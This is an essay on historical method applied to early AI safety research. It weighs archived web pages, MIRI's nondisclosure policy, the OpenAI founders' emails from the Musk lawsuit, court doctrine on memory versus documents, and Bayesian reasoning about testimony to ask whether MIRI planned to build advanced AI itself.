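The number of published conversations depends on editorial policy. By July 2017 MIRI's website listed 80, of which 19 dated from 2013 and 56 from 2014. MIRI's staff kept talking to experts after that, but the institute had decided in mid-2014 to give interviews a lower priority because they seemed to be yielding less, according to Luke Muehlhauser, its director until 2015. He also wrote that nearly all the interviews had begun in 2013 or early 2014, even those published much later, so the opinions in an interview may be much older than its publication date.

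Outside surveys of the field show how an organisation looked to someone who did not work there. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* reviewed the year's work to help donors choose between organisations. It called MIRI the "largest pure-play AI existential risk group", meaning the largest that worked on nothing else, and said academics were unlikely to produce the kind of mathematics MIRI did. Such surveys are useful for comparing groups because they apply one person's standards to many of them. But the review said that the most important funder of this kind of work was probably much better informed. A literature review also has little evidence about an organisation that stops publishing, as MIRI largely did in November 2018.

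### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

In the 2018 update, Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Soares gave several reasons for MIRI's nondisclosure policy. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas took time that researchers could spend developing better ones. An insight into how to align AI might also help someone build more powerful AI, and it could take years to find out whether it would. Researchers who worried about this had been avoiding whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely in rooms and retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from outside scientists and more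 difficulty for donors trying to judge whether the work deserved support. MIRI had not adopted it years earlier because of these drawbacks.

Because of the policy, MIRI's publications from these years make it seem more purely theoretical than it was. Outsiders could still read some of the recent work on agent foundations, including "Embedded Agency", an introduction to the subject that Garrabrant and Abram Demski had published shortly before the announcement. But MIRI kept private the details of its new research directions, which involved writing software to test the researchers' intuitions. This hidden work was not a turn to experiments on neural networks. Soares wrote that MIRI's staff were "not particularly focused" on them, and one aim was to find an alternative to the methods by which neural networks learn.

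Some claims from this period have no published work behind them. Soares mentioned in a post that he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns how an agent can trust the successors it builds. He wrote that a paper would be out "soon", "Or, at least, eventually", so readers of the post could not check the solution themselves.

MIRI had also held work back before 2018. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, said the group had tried "paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, and had done something similar with an earlier theory of decision-making. Because of this delay, publication dates can mislead anyone trying to work out when MIRI's researchers had an idea.

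### Checking dates and edits

Web pages change, and their owners don't always say so. The Wayback Machine, a public archive, keeps dated copies of many of them. Its first copy of the institute's website is from 14 September 2000, seven weeks after the founding. A page may be much older than its first archived copy. A reader can date a change of wording to the period between the last copy without the new sentence and the first copy with it. Timelines uses archived copies in the same way to establish, for example, that MIRI's old address, singinst.org, began to redirect to singularity.org between 16 and 28 June 2012.

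MIRI moved its website again in February 2013, from singularity.org to intelligence.org, and by that August a separate organisation, Singularity University, was running the old address. A link from 2012 may therefore lead to the wrong institution now, although the archive can still show what used to be there. Copies of some documents may also be missing. The oldest surviving post on MIRI's blog dates from July 2007, and it is impossible to tell from the blog alone whether there were earlier ones.

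MIRI's post on its research plans for 2018, published in March, lists "embedded world-models" among the institute's research areas. The original phrase was "naturalized world-models". MIRI changed it because Garrabrant had changed his terminology, according to a note at the top dated 23 November. Without the note, a historian of the idea could reasonably have concluded that MIRI was using the new term eight months before it did. Readers can check for other changes by looking for an archived copy from before the November edit.

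Titles and version numbers also need checking. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" was first called "Collective Volition", so a search for the familiar title will miss the earliest discussion of it. He released version 0.9 of "Creating Friendly AI" in April 2001 and version 1.0 in June. LessWrong opened in February 2009 with posts he had already published on another blog, Overcoming Bias, so some posts on the site predate its launch. A disclaimer added to the top of an old essay is evidence of what the author thought when adding it, not when writing the essay.

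Wikis make it easier to tell contemporaneous accounts from later ones because they keep every version of a page. The first version of Wikipedia's article on MIRI is from April 2004, and anyone can use the revision history to compare what editors wrote about the institute then with what they wrote after ChatGPT was released.

### The papers from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

All these documents were intended for an audience outside the organisation. The best-known private records from the period became public because of a lawsuit. Elon Musk founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever in December 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, arguing that the others had turned a charity he had funded into a business. Court filings and OpenAI's blog posts then made many of the founders' emails public, and a LessWrong user called habryka collected them in *OpenAI Email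 Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

The emails show the founders writing their public statement of purpose. Three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman a draft of the opening paragraphs and commented that the whole point of the release was "to attract top talent". Musk in his draft and Altman in his revision both wrote that OpenAI would work for the benefit of humanity, free of any obligation to make money, and would spread AI technology as broadly as possible. Google appears in neither version, although when Altman first proposed the project to Musk, in May 2015, he argued that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

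The private explanation of openness also differed from the public one. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Sutskever replied to Musk and the others that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

The emails add rivalry and recruitment to the motives that OpenAI gave in public, but they don't show that the public motives were a pretence. Altman also wrote privately, in June 2015, that "safety should be a first-class requirement", and before the launch he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any dangerous technology. The founders didn't try to hide every doubt about openness, either. In March 2016 Brockman wrote in a draft reply to a *Wired* fact checker that it might be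 better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, though the draft did not mention recruitment.

Private letters can also show the reasons and promises behind a public number. Musk wanted the launch announcement to state a $1 billion funding commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others did not. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported that OpenAI later put Musk's contributions to the nonprofit at under $45 million and all other donors' combined contributions at over $90 million.

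On some questions the emails are better evidence than interviews. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI researchers still lacked key ideas, and that huge computing clusters were worth having but "play a less important role". In July 2017, in an email that OpenAI released during the lawsuit, he wrote that the company would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year. The emails show a change of emphasis within those seventeen months, which someone recalling it today might easily place earlier.

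Brockman testified that his journal entries were "never meant for the world to see", according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk was going to hit me, OpenAI executive says at trial*. That makes flattery less likely, but people also use journals to try out thoughts they later drop. In his notes from 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote "we truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. A reader could quote that day's notes to argue either that Brockman was scheming or that he was scrupulous.

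Lawyers on both sides chose which sentences to quote. Musk's filing said he had insisted that OpenAI remain an essentially "philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed a longer passage from the notes of the September 2017 call, in which Musk said they needed to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and takes the form of a company. The longer passage badly undermines the filing's use of the phrase.

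But OpenAI was also selective. Its post omits Musk's email of 20 September 2017, in which he told the others to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". It also omits a question Brockman wrote in his journal that month: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Both appear in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

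The judge's order is not a neutral history either, because at that stage of a case a court must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion, which was mostly Musk's. The order repeats, as background, that Musk insisted throughout the discussions on a "philanthropic endeavor". A historian who took that phrase from the order because a judge's summary seemed safer than a litigant's would be repeating Musk's version of the call.

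Rules of evidence exclude more of the papers. In the same court's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), the judge excluded social media posts from May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained their reasons for leaving. The posts were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert, and Musk had no other relevant use for them. A historian would value them as a first-hand explanation written close to the event. The judge also excluded the published results of a law firm's investigation into Altman's dismissal in 2023, partly to avoid a trial within the trial. These decisions may have been fair to the parties, but the judge did not make them to preserve a balanced record.

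Even the wording of a released email may be uncertain. Readers commenting on *OpenAI Email Archives* found that a sentence Sutskever wrote about making a final commitment differs between the court's exhibit and OpenAI's website. One version has "given the non-solicit agreement" and the other "(even the non-solicit agreement)", which makes the agreement part of what he and Brockman were about to promise rather than a circumstance of the commitment. Habryka, who had used AI to transcribe the emails, checked every one against the originals and found that the software had corrected a typo of Altman's and left out one message.

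The trial did not settle which reading of the founders' motives was right. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the jury found Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims. The case ended before jurors could consider its merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

Much of the founding also happened in conversations that nobody wrote down. One commenter on the archive, who had read leaked emails from similar situations, inferred from the lack of such discussions in meeting minutes that people at this level never rationally discuss the considerations. Another replied that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, had both met Bostrom in 2015, and had clearly talked at length. The emails also suggest that some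 conversations are missing from the record. Musk's whole reply to Altman's proposal of May 2015 was "Probably worth a conversation". The next message in the archive is from a month later. By then Altman had a mission, a governance structure and a plan for the first hires, and Musk answered, "Agree on all".

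## How to weigh memories against documents

Courts often face gaps like the undocumented month between Musk and Altman. Judges have to decide what people said or intended years earlier, using incomplete documents and witnesses who disagree. English judges have argued openly about whether documents or witnesses deserve more trust.

### The case for documents

The best-known argument for trusting documents over memories is *Evidence based on recollection* (Leggatt, 2013), a passage from the judgment in a commercial dispute, Gestmin v Credit Suisse. People rewrite a memory whenever they retrieve it, and outside information and their own later beliefs can enter it unnoticed. Leggatt argued that people instead picture memory as a fixed record that slowly fades, and so wrongly assume that a vivid memory is probably accurate and a confident witness is probably right. He saw no point in asking witnesses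 whether they were recollecting or reconstructing, because all remembering of distant events involves reconstruction, most of it unconscious.

Preparing for a trial makes witnesses' memories even less reliable. Witnesses often have a stake in one version of events. A lawyer who knows what the case needs usually drafts their statement after they have refreshed their memory with documents, which may include some they never saw at the time. Months later they reread the statement before testifying, and by then they may be remembering the paperwork more than the event.

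Leggatt concluded that a judge in a commercial trial should place "little if any reliance at all" on what witnesses recall of meetings and conversations, and should work from documents and known or probable facts. Leggatt still saw a use for cross-examination, mainly because it lets lawyers test the documents and learn how a witness worked and what motivated them.

Much of this applies to the dispute over early AI safety. Leggatt thought memory especially unreliable about past beliefs, which people revise to match their present ones, and much of the dispute is about past beliefs about neural networks. Someone writing a retrospective essay also prepares much as a witness does. They read old posts, perhaps including some they missed at the time, and show drafts to friends who lived through the same years. Unlike a witness, they face cross-examination only from commenters.

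### The reply in Kogan v Martin

Six years later the Court of Appeal corrected a judge who had followed Leggatt too closely. Nicholas Martin wrote the screenplay of *Florence Foster Jenkins*, a film about a singer, and for much of that time lived with Julia Kogan, an opera singer. Kogan claimed to be a joint author of the screenplay. The trial judge thought both of them honest, quoted Leggatt at length, and decided from documents and agreed facts that Martin was the sole author.

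In *Martin v Kogan* (2019), the Court of Appeal called this approach a serious error. Leggatt had been writing about commercial cases, in which people write a great deal down. Kogan said that she and Martin had bounced ideas off each other at speed, while Martin said he had used her as a sounding board. A couple at home were unlikely to have documented enough to show which description was right. A judge may disbelieve sworn evidence but has to explain why, and can't ignore it.

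The documents were also weaker evidence than the trial judge had thought. In March 2012 Kogan sent Martin some comments on his outline and told him to ignore whatever he pleased, since "this is totally your baby". The judge took her emails from this period to show that she had only been proofreading. Kogan testified that they had been sending drafts back and forth, that Martin had mostly followed her suggestions on plot and character, and that she was being tactful because he was getting irritated. Her email was genuine, was written at the time, and seemed to hurt her own case, but someone who read only the email could easily misjudge it.

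The trial judge had also passed over papers that helped Kogan, including a draft email in which Martin wrote that she had been intimately involved in developing the main character. A different judge retried the case, and in 2021 found that she was a joint author with a 20% share.

Another judge, Judge Gore, had already objected to the way courts were using Gestmin. He pointed out that Leggatt's remarks were not a legal principle and that Leggatt had evaluated no expert evidence or professional literature on memory, according to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust* (2019). The second objection is fair as a matter of procedure, but the hindsight experiments mostly support Leggatt on how people remember their past beliefs.

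Even a plentiful written record can preserve mistakes. In *Judging Truth from Memory*, a November 2023 lecture, Lord Justice Popplewell pointed out that people make many of their errors while forming a memory, before they write anything down. Someone who goes into a meeting hoping for agreement may hear it where there was none, and their note that afternoon will repeat the error.

*Encoding of memories, witness and documentary evidence*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, describes a case in which two honest witnesses disagreed about what someone had said at a meeting eight years earlier. One of them had written a note within a day of the meeting. Another firm, Wikborg Rein, reports that the judge considered the documents alongside both accounts, the parties' motives and the inherent probability of each account. The case showed that a party can challenge a note's accuracy without accusing its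 writer of dishonesty.

Popplewell thought courts had come to undervalue memory. He cited a study by Hirst and colleagues, who questioned people repeatedly over ten years about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their subjects forgot a lot in the first year and little more after that. If this holds generally, a 2026 recollection of a 2013 meeting may be nearly as good as one from 2015. But the researchers asked about facts such as the number of planes, which no later outcome gave people a reason to revise. Later outcomes can give people a reason to revise their memory of a forecast about neural networks, and Popplewell agreed with Leggatt that memory is weakest on what someone believed or intended.

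Like a company, MIRI published plans and budgets, and Leggatt's advice makes sense for those. But its researchers also worked out ideas informally, as people in a household do, on walks and at private retreats. Anyone who relied only on documents would risk repeating the trial judge's error about Kogan.

### Einstein and the Michelson-Morley experiment

Historians of physics have had similar trouble with Einstein's recollections. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light waves, and found no sign of it. Textbooks have often presented Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity as a response to this result. Late in life, Einstein mostly denied this. He wrote in a 1954 letter that the result had not had a considerable influence on him and that he did not remember whether he had known of it when he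 wrote his paper.

Van Dongen (2009), in *On the role of the Michelson-Morley experiment*, compared these denials with older evidence. On 10 September 1899 Einstein wrote to his fiancée, Mileva Marić, about his own idea for an ether experiment. In his next letter, from about 28 September, he said he had read an article by Wilhelm Wien that described thirteen experiments on the question, with two paragraphs on Michelson and Morley's. In May 1921 Einstein told an audience at a Chicago school that as a student he had thought about detecting the Earth's motion, then saw that others had already tried, "in particular by your compatriot, Michelson".

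Van Dongen trusts the Chicago talk more than the later denials, partly because it fits the letters. The older Einstein had also come to believe that physicists should find the laws of nature through mathematics. Van Dongen argues that this belief changed how Einstein remembered his own research, so that he gave experiments a smaller role in it.

The Chicago talk has weaknesses of its own. Einstein gave it sixteen years after publishing his theory, and in Michelson's home city, where a compliment to Michelson would have been welcome. According to *From Drag to Invariance* (2025), the historian Gerald Holton distinguished what Einstein said when people asked him about Michelson from what he said unprompted. When Einstein volunteered an account, he consistently stressed Fizeau's experiment with light in moving water and the aberration of starlight instead.

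The letters make it very likely that Einstein had read about the experiment six years before his paper, but they can't show how much it mattered to him. The only evidence of that is his testimony, which *Einstein Chases a Light Beam* (2012), quoting Holton, describes as ranging from "considerable influence" to "a negligible effect". Similarly, a forum comment from 2012 could prove that a safety researcher knew about a new image classifier without showing that it affected their plans.

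Old letters can themselves be recollections. In 2002 letters came to light in which the physicist Niels Bohr contradicted Werner Heisenberg's benign account of visiting him in occupied Copenhagen in 1941, as Doel and Söderqvist recount in *Writing Recent Science*. But Bohr only began drafting the letters in 1957, in response to Heisenberg's account, so historians who compare the two versions are comparing memories.

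For *The conflict of memories and documents* (Hoddeson, 2006), Lillian Hoddeson, a physicist turned historian, went back to her long interviews with Edward Teller, Richard Feynman and other physicists to examine how people construct their memories. The archive that holds *Interview of David Lazarus* (Szymborski and Hoddeson, 1981) warns readers that later experiences, contact with other people, and feelings about an event can change how someone remembers it.

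When a memory conflicts with a document, a historian can try to explain the conflict as well as decide which is right. That means asking when the memory took its present form and what the person had read, heard or come to believe by then. Van Dongen did this with Einstein, and it gave him a reason to prefer one recollection to another.

### What people remember that nobody wrote down

Important exchanges often leave no written record. Hoyle, in *Oral History*, quotes the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr.'s remark that the typewriter vastly increased the flow of paper while the telephone vastly reduced its importance. A statesman with something urgent and secret to communicate would call. Researchers who share an office can talk in person, which leaves no written record either.

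Persuasion is especially hard to document. Minutes may show who proposed a decision, but the person who changed everyone's mind may have done so in an unrecorded conversation. The judges in *Martin v Kogan* compared joint writing to two people solving a crossword together. When an answer comes out of a discussion, it may be easier to say who spoke it first than who contributed to it. Participants may still remember being persuaded and who persuaded them.

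Writers also leave out what their readers take for granted. MIRI's April 2013 post doesn't compare mathematics with machine learning experiments, perhaps because nobody there thought of the comparison or because everyone considered the answer too obvious to mention. We can't tell which from the post, but someone who worked at MIRI then might know.

Interviewers need to take some care not to suggest the answer. Popplewell notes that the police invite a witness to tell the story unaided before asking about details, because free narrative gives the most accurate answers and direct questions give the most complete ones. An interviewer could begin with "What else did you consider doing in 2013?" and see whether neural networks come up. If the interviewer mentions them first, it is hard to tell whether the witness would have thought of them unprompted.

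A mistaken memory can be informative too. Portelli's *The Peculiarities of Oral History* valued interviews partly because they reveal what people now think they did. If a MIRI veteran wrongly insisted that the institute had always expected deep learning to succeed, we would learn little about its views in 2010, but we would have quite good evidence of what the veteran thinks it should have expected.

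### Descriptions that become available later

Sometimes an old document and a later account differ without either being wrong. In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it down at once. The Chronicler's record for 1618 would be complete and accurate, but it could not contain the sentence "The Thirty Years War began in 1618". That sentence depends on the war ending in 1648. Danto called it a narrative sentence, meaning one that describes an event by reference to something that happened later. Nobody could have known such a sentence to be true when the event took place.

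Narrative sentences involve no hindsight bias. A historian who writes that the Thirty Years War began in 1618 is not suggesting that anyone in 1618 expected thirty years of fighting.

The label "theory-first" is harmless when it describes the order of events. MIRI concentrated on mathematics from 2013, and many safety researchers later turned to experiments on machine learning systems. It is now true that this part of the field began with theory, although nobody could have known in 2013 what would follow. The absence of the phrase from MIRI's old posts would not be evidence against this description.

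People also use "theory-first" for a strategy in which researchers mean to understand safe agents mathematically before experimenting, or instead of it. The order of events can't establish that researchers had this intention. Someone might start with theory because they plan to run experiments afterwards, because they expect experiments to teach them nothing, or because they are good at mathematics. A historian who infers the strategy from the order of events alone may credit researchers with a decision they never made.

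Critics can make the same mistake. "MIRI passed over the technology that led to ChatGPT" is a narrative sentence. It is not by itself a criticism, and it applies to almost everyone who was working on AI in 2010. One way to avoid the mistake is to restate a claim in words that someone could have used at the time, then look for evidence for that version.

### Hoop tests and smoking-gun tests

Political scientists who study single events use a method called process tracing. They work out what traces each rival explanation would have left if it were true, then look for those traces. Some traces are much more informative than others, and researchers now use the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's names for two kinds of test.

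In a hoop test, the historian looks for something that would almost certainly exist if the claim were true. The claim becomes very doubtful if it is missing, but finding it adds only a little support, because rival claims may pass the same test. For example, Michelson's experiment can't have influenced Einstein's 1905 paper unless Einstein knew of it by then. The letter about Wien's article is enough for this claim to pass the test, but Einstein could have read those two paragraphs and thought no more about them.

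In a smoking-gun test, the historian looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false. Finding it strongly supports the claim, but not finding it weakens the claim only a little, because many true claims leave no such evidence. A notebook from 1904 in which Einstein derived his principle from Michelson's result would be a smoking gun. The Facebook comment about "the royal road to AGI" that Yarrow remembered would be another, if the question were whether Yudkowsky ever wrote it.

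It is best to choose the tests before searching, because a historian who chooses them afterward may be tempted to treat whatever turns up as a smoking gun and to dismiss a failed hoop test as unimportant. Both tests suit the most ambitious claim about MIRI's plans, that it meant to build advanced AI itself.

### Working out the odds

Most evidence is less decisive than either test suggests, and Bayes' rule gives a way to count it. For two rival accounts A and B and a piece of evidence E, the rule in odds form is:

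$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing the evidence. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how much more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is. A ratio of 1 means the evidence makes no difference. Evidence that passes a smoking-gun test has a very high ratio, because it would hardly ever exist if A were false. Failing a hoop test gives a ratio close to zero.

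Suppose a research institute held a planning retreat in 2012. In account A, the researchers discussed experimenting on neural networks and decided against it. In account B, they never discussed it. A historian initially thinks B is twice as likely as A, so the odds of A are 1 to 2, or a probability of about 33%.

Ana, who was at the retreat, now recalls the discussion. The historian guesses there is a 60% chance she would say this if the discussion happened and a 20% chance if it did not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises the probability that the discussion happened from about 33% to 60%. The 20% may be too low, since Ana knows how neural networks turned out and may have rebuilt her memory to include them. If it were 40%, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5 and the probability would rise to 43%.

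Ben was there too and gives the same account. If the historian treats Ben's evidence like Ana's and multiplies by 3 again, the odds reach 9 to 2, or 82%. But suppose Ben and Ana had dinner last month and talked about the retreat. After hearing Ana's story, Ben might well repeat it whether or not it was true, with a probability of perhaps 90% if the discussion happened and 75% if it did not. His likelihood ratio is then 1.2, and the probability rises only from 60% to 64%. The historian who got 82% had counted much of Ana's testimony twice. The correct ratio for Ben depends on how likely his account is given that he has already heard hers:

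$$\frac{P(\text{Ana, Ben} \mid A)}{P(\text{Ana, Ben} \mid B)} = \frac{P(\text{Ana} \mid A)}{P(\text{Ana} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(\text{Ben} \mid \text{Ana}, A)}{P(\text{Ben} \mid \text{Ana}, B)}$$

Now the historian finds a printed schedule for the retreat that lists a session on whether to experiment with neural networks. Such an entry might survive 30% of the time if the discussion happened and 2% of the time if it did not, perhaps because the organisers planned the session and then dropped it. The ratio of 15 raises the probability from 64% to 96%, which makes the schedule far stronger evidence than the two witnesses' accounts combined.

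These percentages are guesses, and another historian could choose different ones. Writing them down still helps two people who disagree about the retreat find out whether they disagree about Ana's memory, Ben's dinner or the reliability of schedules.

### Finding out whether sources are independent

Witnesses can lose their independence without talking to each other if they have all read the same account. Popplewell warned judges against a "numbers game", because one inaccurate note can shape the memories of everyone who reads it. If five witnesses have read the note, their agreement with it may add almost no evidence. In AI safety, a well-known retrospective essay could easily have this effect on people who were present at the events but had half forgotten the details.

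Sources that cite one another cause the same trouble. In the case described by Quarterly Medical Law Review, Judge Gore complained that Leggatt's argument seemed to grow more authoritative as more judges relied on it. They may have had good reasons for agreeing, but the number of citations doesn't show that they checked the psychology.

Agreement among ten veterans of 2012 AI safety research is weaker evidence than it looks, even if they have never met or read each other's posts. They all now know about ChatGPT, and hindsight bias would push many of their memories in the same direction.

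Group interviews have a similar drawback. Doel and Söderqvist describe the Wellcome Trust Centre's Witness Seminars, which bring scientists and doctors together to discuss episodes in recent medicine. Participants can correct one another and may remind each other of things they would not have recalled alone, but afterwards it is hard to know who remembered what. A long comment thread in which veterans compare their memories has the same problem. A historian who wants independent accounts should ask people to write theirs down before the conversation starts, and ask what they have reread and whom they have talked to since the events.

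### When silence in the record is evidence

Suppose the historian of the invented retreat had found no mention of neural networks in its papers. How much this matters depends on which papers survive. With only the one-page schedule, the historian would expect to find no mention 70% of the time if the discussion happened and 98% of the time if it did not. The probability that the discussion happened then drops from 64% to 56%. But if full notes of every session survive, they might omit a real discussion only 5% of the time, and the probability falls to 8%.

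The lack of a record counts against a claim when, if the claim were true, someone would probably have written it down, the document would probably have survived, and the person searching would probably have found it. If any of these is doubtful, the lack of a record means much less. English courts use a similar rule. According to *The importance of contemporary documents*, by the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row, a missing document may be "conspicuous by its absence" when it probably would have existed if the witness were right and the side relying on the witness is responsible for not producing it.

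The trial judge counted Kogan's silence against her claim of joint authorship. She had not objected when Martin registered the drafts in his name alone, and she had not asked for a share of the income until April 2014. The appeal judges in *Martin v Kogan* thought it hardly surprising that someone would not press for public credit while supporting a partner's career. Kogan might have kept quiet whether or not she was a joint author, so her silence was poor evidence that she wasn't.

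Einstein's failure to name Michelson in 1905 is also weak evidence, but for a different reason. His paper cites no other papers, and it mentions unsuccessful attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether without naming any of them.

Under MIRI's nondisclosure policy of November 2018, the absence of a published result shows very little about whether its researchers had one. The absence of a large project from MIRI's earlier public plans is stronger evidence that it wasn't planning one, because such a project would have needed staff and money, and MIRI had to raise that money from readers of its blog. An omission from those plans shows less about whether MIRI had considered and rejected an option, because donors had no particular need to hear about it.

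### The dispute over Moravcsik's sources

All these calculations assume that the documents contain what the historian reports. Scholars argued at length over whether this was true of *The Choice for Europe* (1998), by the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik. Moravcsik held that governments had built what became the European Union mainly for commercial reasons. He included even the French president Charles de Gaulle, whom most scholars thought had grand geopolitical aims. In Moravcsik's account, de Gaulle cared most about selling French farm products, and his geopolitical talk was largely a "deliberate deception".

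Moravcsik claimed to follow a strict rule of preferring primary sources to secondary ones and "hard" primary sources to "soft" ones. Interviews conducted decades after an event are recollections, but his examples of hard sources included more than a hundred interviews he had conducted himself, as a reviewer noted in a symposium on his book *The Choice for Europe*. The reviewer doubted that his practice differed much from that of his colleagues.

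Lieshout, Segers and Vleuten checked the references for Moravcsik's account of de Gaulle's policy in *De Gaulle, Moravcsik, and The Choice for Europe* (2004). They judged 127 of the 221 inaccurate, according to an online appendix to *Is Liberal Intergovernmentalism Regressive?* (2019). Many of the references dealt with a different topic or a different set of negotiations, and Moravcsik had taken others out of context. The 2019 critics rechecked more of his sources and reported that the evidence for deliberate deception consisted of a single memorandum by Alain Peyrefitte, an associate of de Gaulle's, which Moravcsik had cited from a secondary work. They also said that Moravcsik had never replied to the 2004 article.

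In *Charles de Gaulle and Europe* (2012), Moravcsik maintained that nobody had produced much documentary evidence against him, and accused his opponents of selective quotation. His best example is the January 1963 press conference at which de Gaulle vetoed British entry to the Common Market. The historian Garret Martin had used an answer about nuclear forces from it to argue that de Gaulle's European policy was about independence from America. But de Gaulle's answer to the question about Britain ran to 1,877 words, almost entirely about trade and agriculture. Moravcsik did moderate his own claim somewhat, conceding that de Gaulle also had sincere geopolitical motives.

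Prior beliefs mattered on both sides. Moravcsik quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg's admission in 2000 that "without looking at a single document" he had assumed Moravcsik could not be right. Trachtenberg then examined the evidence in *De Gaulle, Moravcsik, and Europe*, and by 2012, according to Moravcsik, he had moved closer to the commercial explanation. Vanke (2000), in *Reconstructing De Gaulle*, opened his criticism by pointing to over two thousand books and articles that credited de Gaulle with a fixed geopolitical vision. Their number would carry more weight if each were based on a separate examination of the evidence on the Common Market.

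An irrelevant reference has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change how likely readers think a thesis is. Moravcsik's thesis loses the support that readers thought the 127 bad references gave it, but that doesn't make it false. Readers have to go back to what they believed before they counted those references, then weigh the remaining 94 along with sources anyone can read in full, such as the press conference. They also have good reason to stop taking Moravcsik's quotations on trust.

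Recollections of early AI safety are much easier to check than recollections of French diplomacy, because many of the documents are online and in English. Before accepting a quotation in a retrospective essay, a reader can open the original, confirm its date, and see whether it is about neural networks at all.

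## Whether MIRI planned to build advanced AI itself

People who argue about whether MIRI planned to build advanced AI itself often have different claims in mind. One is that MIRI was already writing the software. Another is that it intended to do so later, alone or with a team it had gathered, once the theory was ready. A third is that it hoped somebody else would use its theory. If MIRI had been building an AI, the evidence would include code, programmers and bills, but an intention to build one later might have left only a few sentences, because years of mathematics would have come first anyway.

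### Designs, software and mission statements before 2013

The evidence that the institute planned to build advanced AI in its early years is very strong. Yudkowsky began with designs, publishing the first version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" in 1998, two years before the institute existed. According to Timelines, a second version was "rushed out" in May 2000 in time for a conference. "Creating Friendly AI" followed in 2001. In July 2001 the institute announced that it was developing a programming language called Flare to help create a superhuman AI. Dmitriy Myshkin led the work, and the institute acquired flare.org before it cancelled the project in 2003. In April 2003, Yudkowsky was still hoping to recruit brilliant programmers. An institute that only wanted to theorise would have had little use for them or for a new programming language.

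The institute made Ben Goertzel its director of research in 2007. In 2008 it funded another piece of software, with a grant to start OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at general AI. A company called Novamente donated code for the project, and eleven interns worked on it that summer. The institute then lost interest, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. The grant shows that the institute was willing to fund an attempt at general AI, but it is weak evidence about what Yudkowsky planned, because Goertzel's role there was limited to OpenCog.

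The mission on the institute's tax forms moved away from building AI and then partly back. Until 2006 the stated purpose was to create a Friendly AI. For 2007 to 2009 it was to "develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and to foster a community of researchers. In 2010 the institute changed this to developing "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, supporting other people's research, and otherwise improving humanity's chances of survival. That mission did not require the institute to build anything, although "particulars" could include a working design. The 2013 mission was to do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals".

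### MIRI's statements in 2013, and Wei Dai's objections

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, explained in a post that June that the new wording was a compromise between him and Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser hoped that MIRI, or some equivalent organisation, would never need to build Friendly AI itself, but thought he had to remain open to the possibility. He wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI in particular creating Friendly AI, "or at least, a functional equivalent".

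This clause is better evidence than most statements of a charity's official purposes, which can include things the charity never expects to do. Within months, the director explained that he and the founder had wanted different things, and he had no obvious reason to publicize the disagreement.

In a 2013 reply under *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, someone writing on MIRI's behalf went further, defining success "most obviously as actually constructing an FAI" (a Friendly AI). The writer thought it would be very dangerous for MIRI to organise itself in any way that did not involve trying to do this. This is close to conclusive evidence that people at MIRI intended in 2013 to build an AI, but it is only one forum reply, and Muehlhauser's post shows that not everyone at MIRI would have put it so strongly.

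Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had worked on some of the same decision theory problems as Yudkowsky, had opposed the plan since 2004. He returned to it in the 2013 post *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, in which he answered Carl Shulman, a researcher MIRI paid to work on strategy. Shulman expected a good team to adopt very high standards of proof. He thought one of the main reasons to keep the team small was that a small team could actually abandon a design it could not show was safe.

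Dai doubted that any team could meet such standards. A Friendly AI's design would contain many philosophical assumptions, and some of these might become fixed forever once the AI was in charge. But philosophers had almost never solved a significant problem thoroughly enough to agree on the answer. Given that record, a team that needed correct answers to several such problems was very unlikely to have them, however sure it felt.

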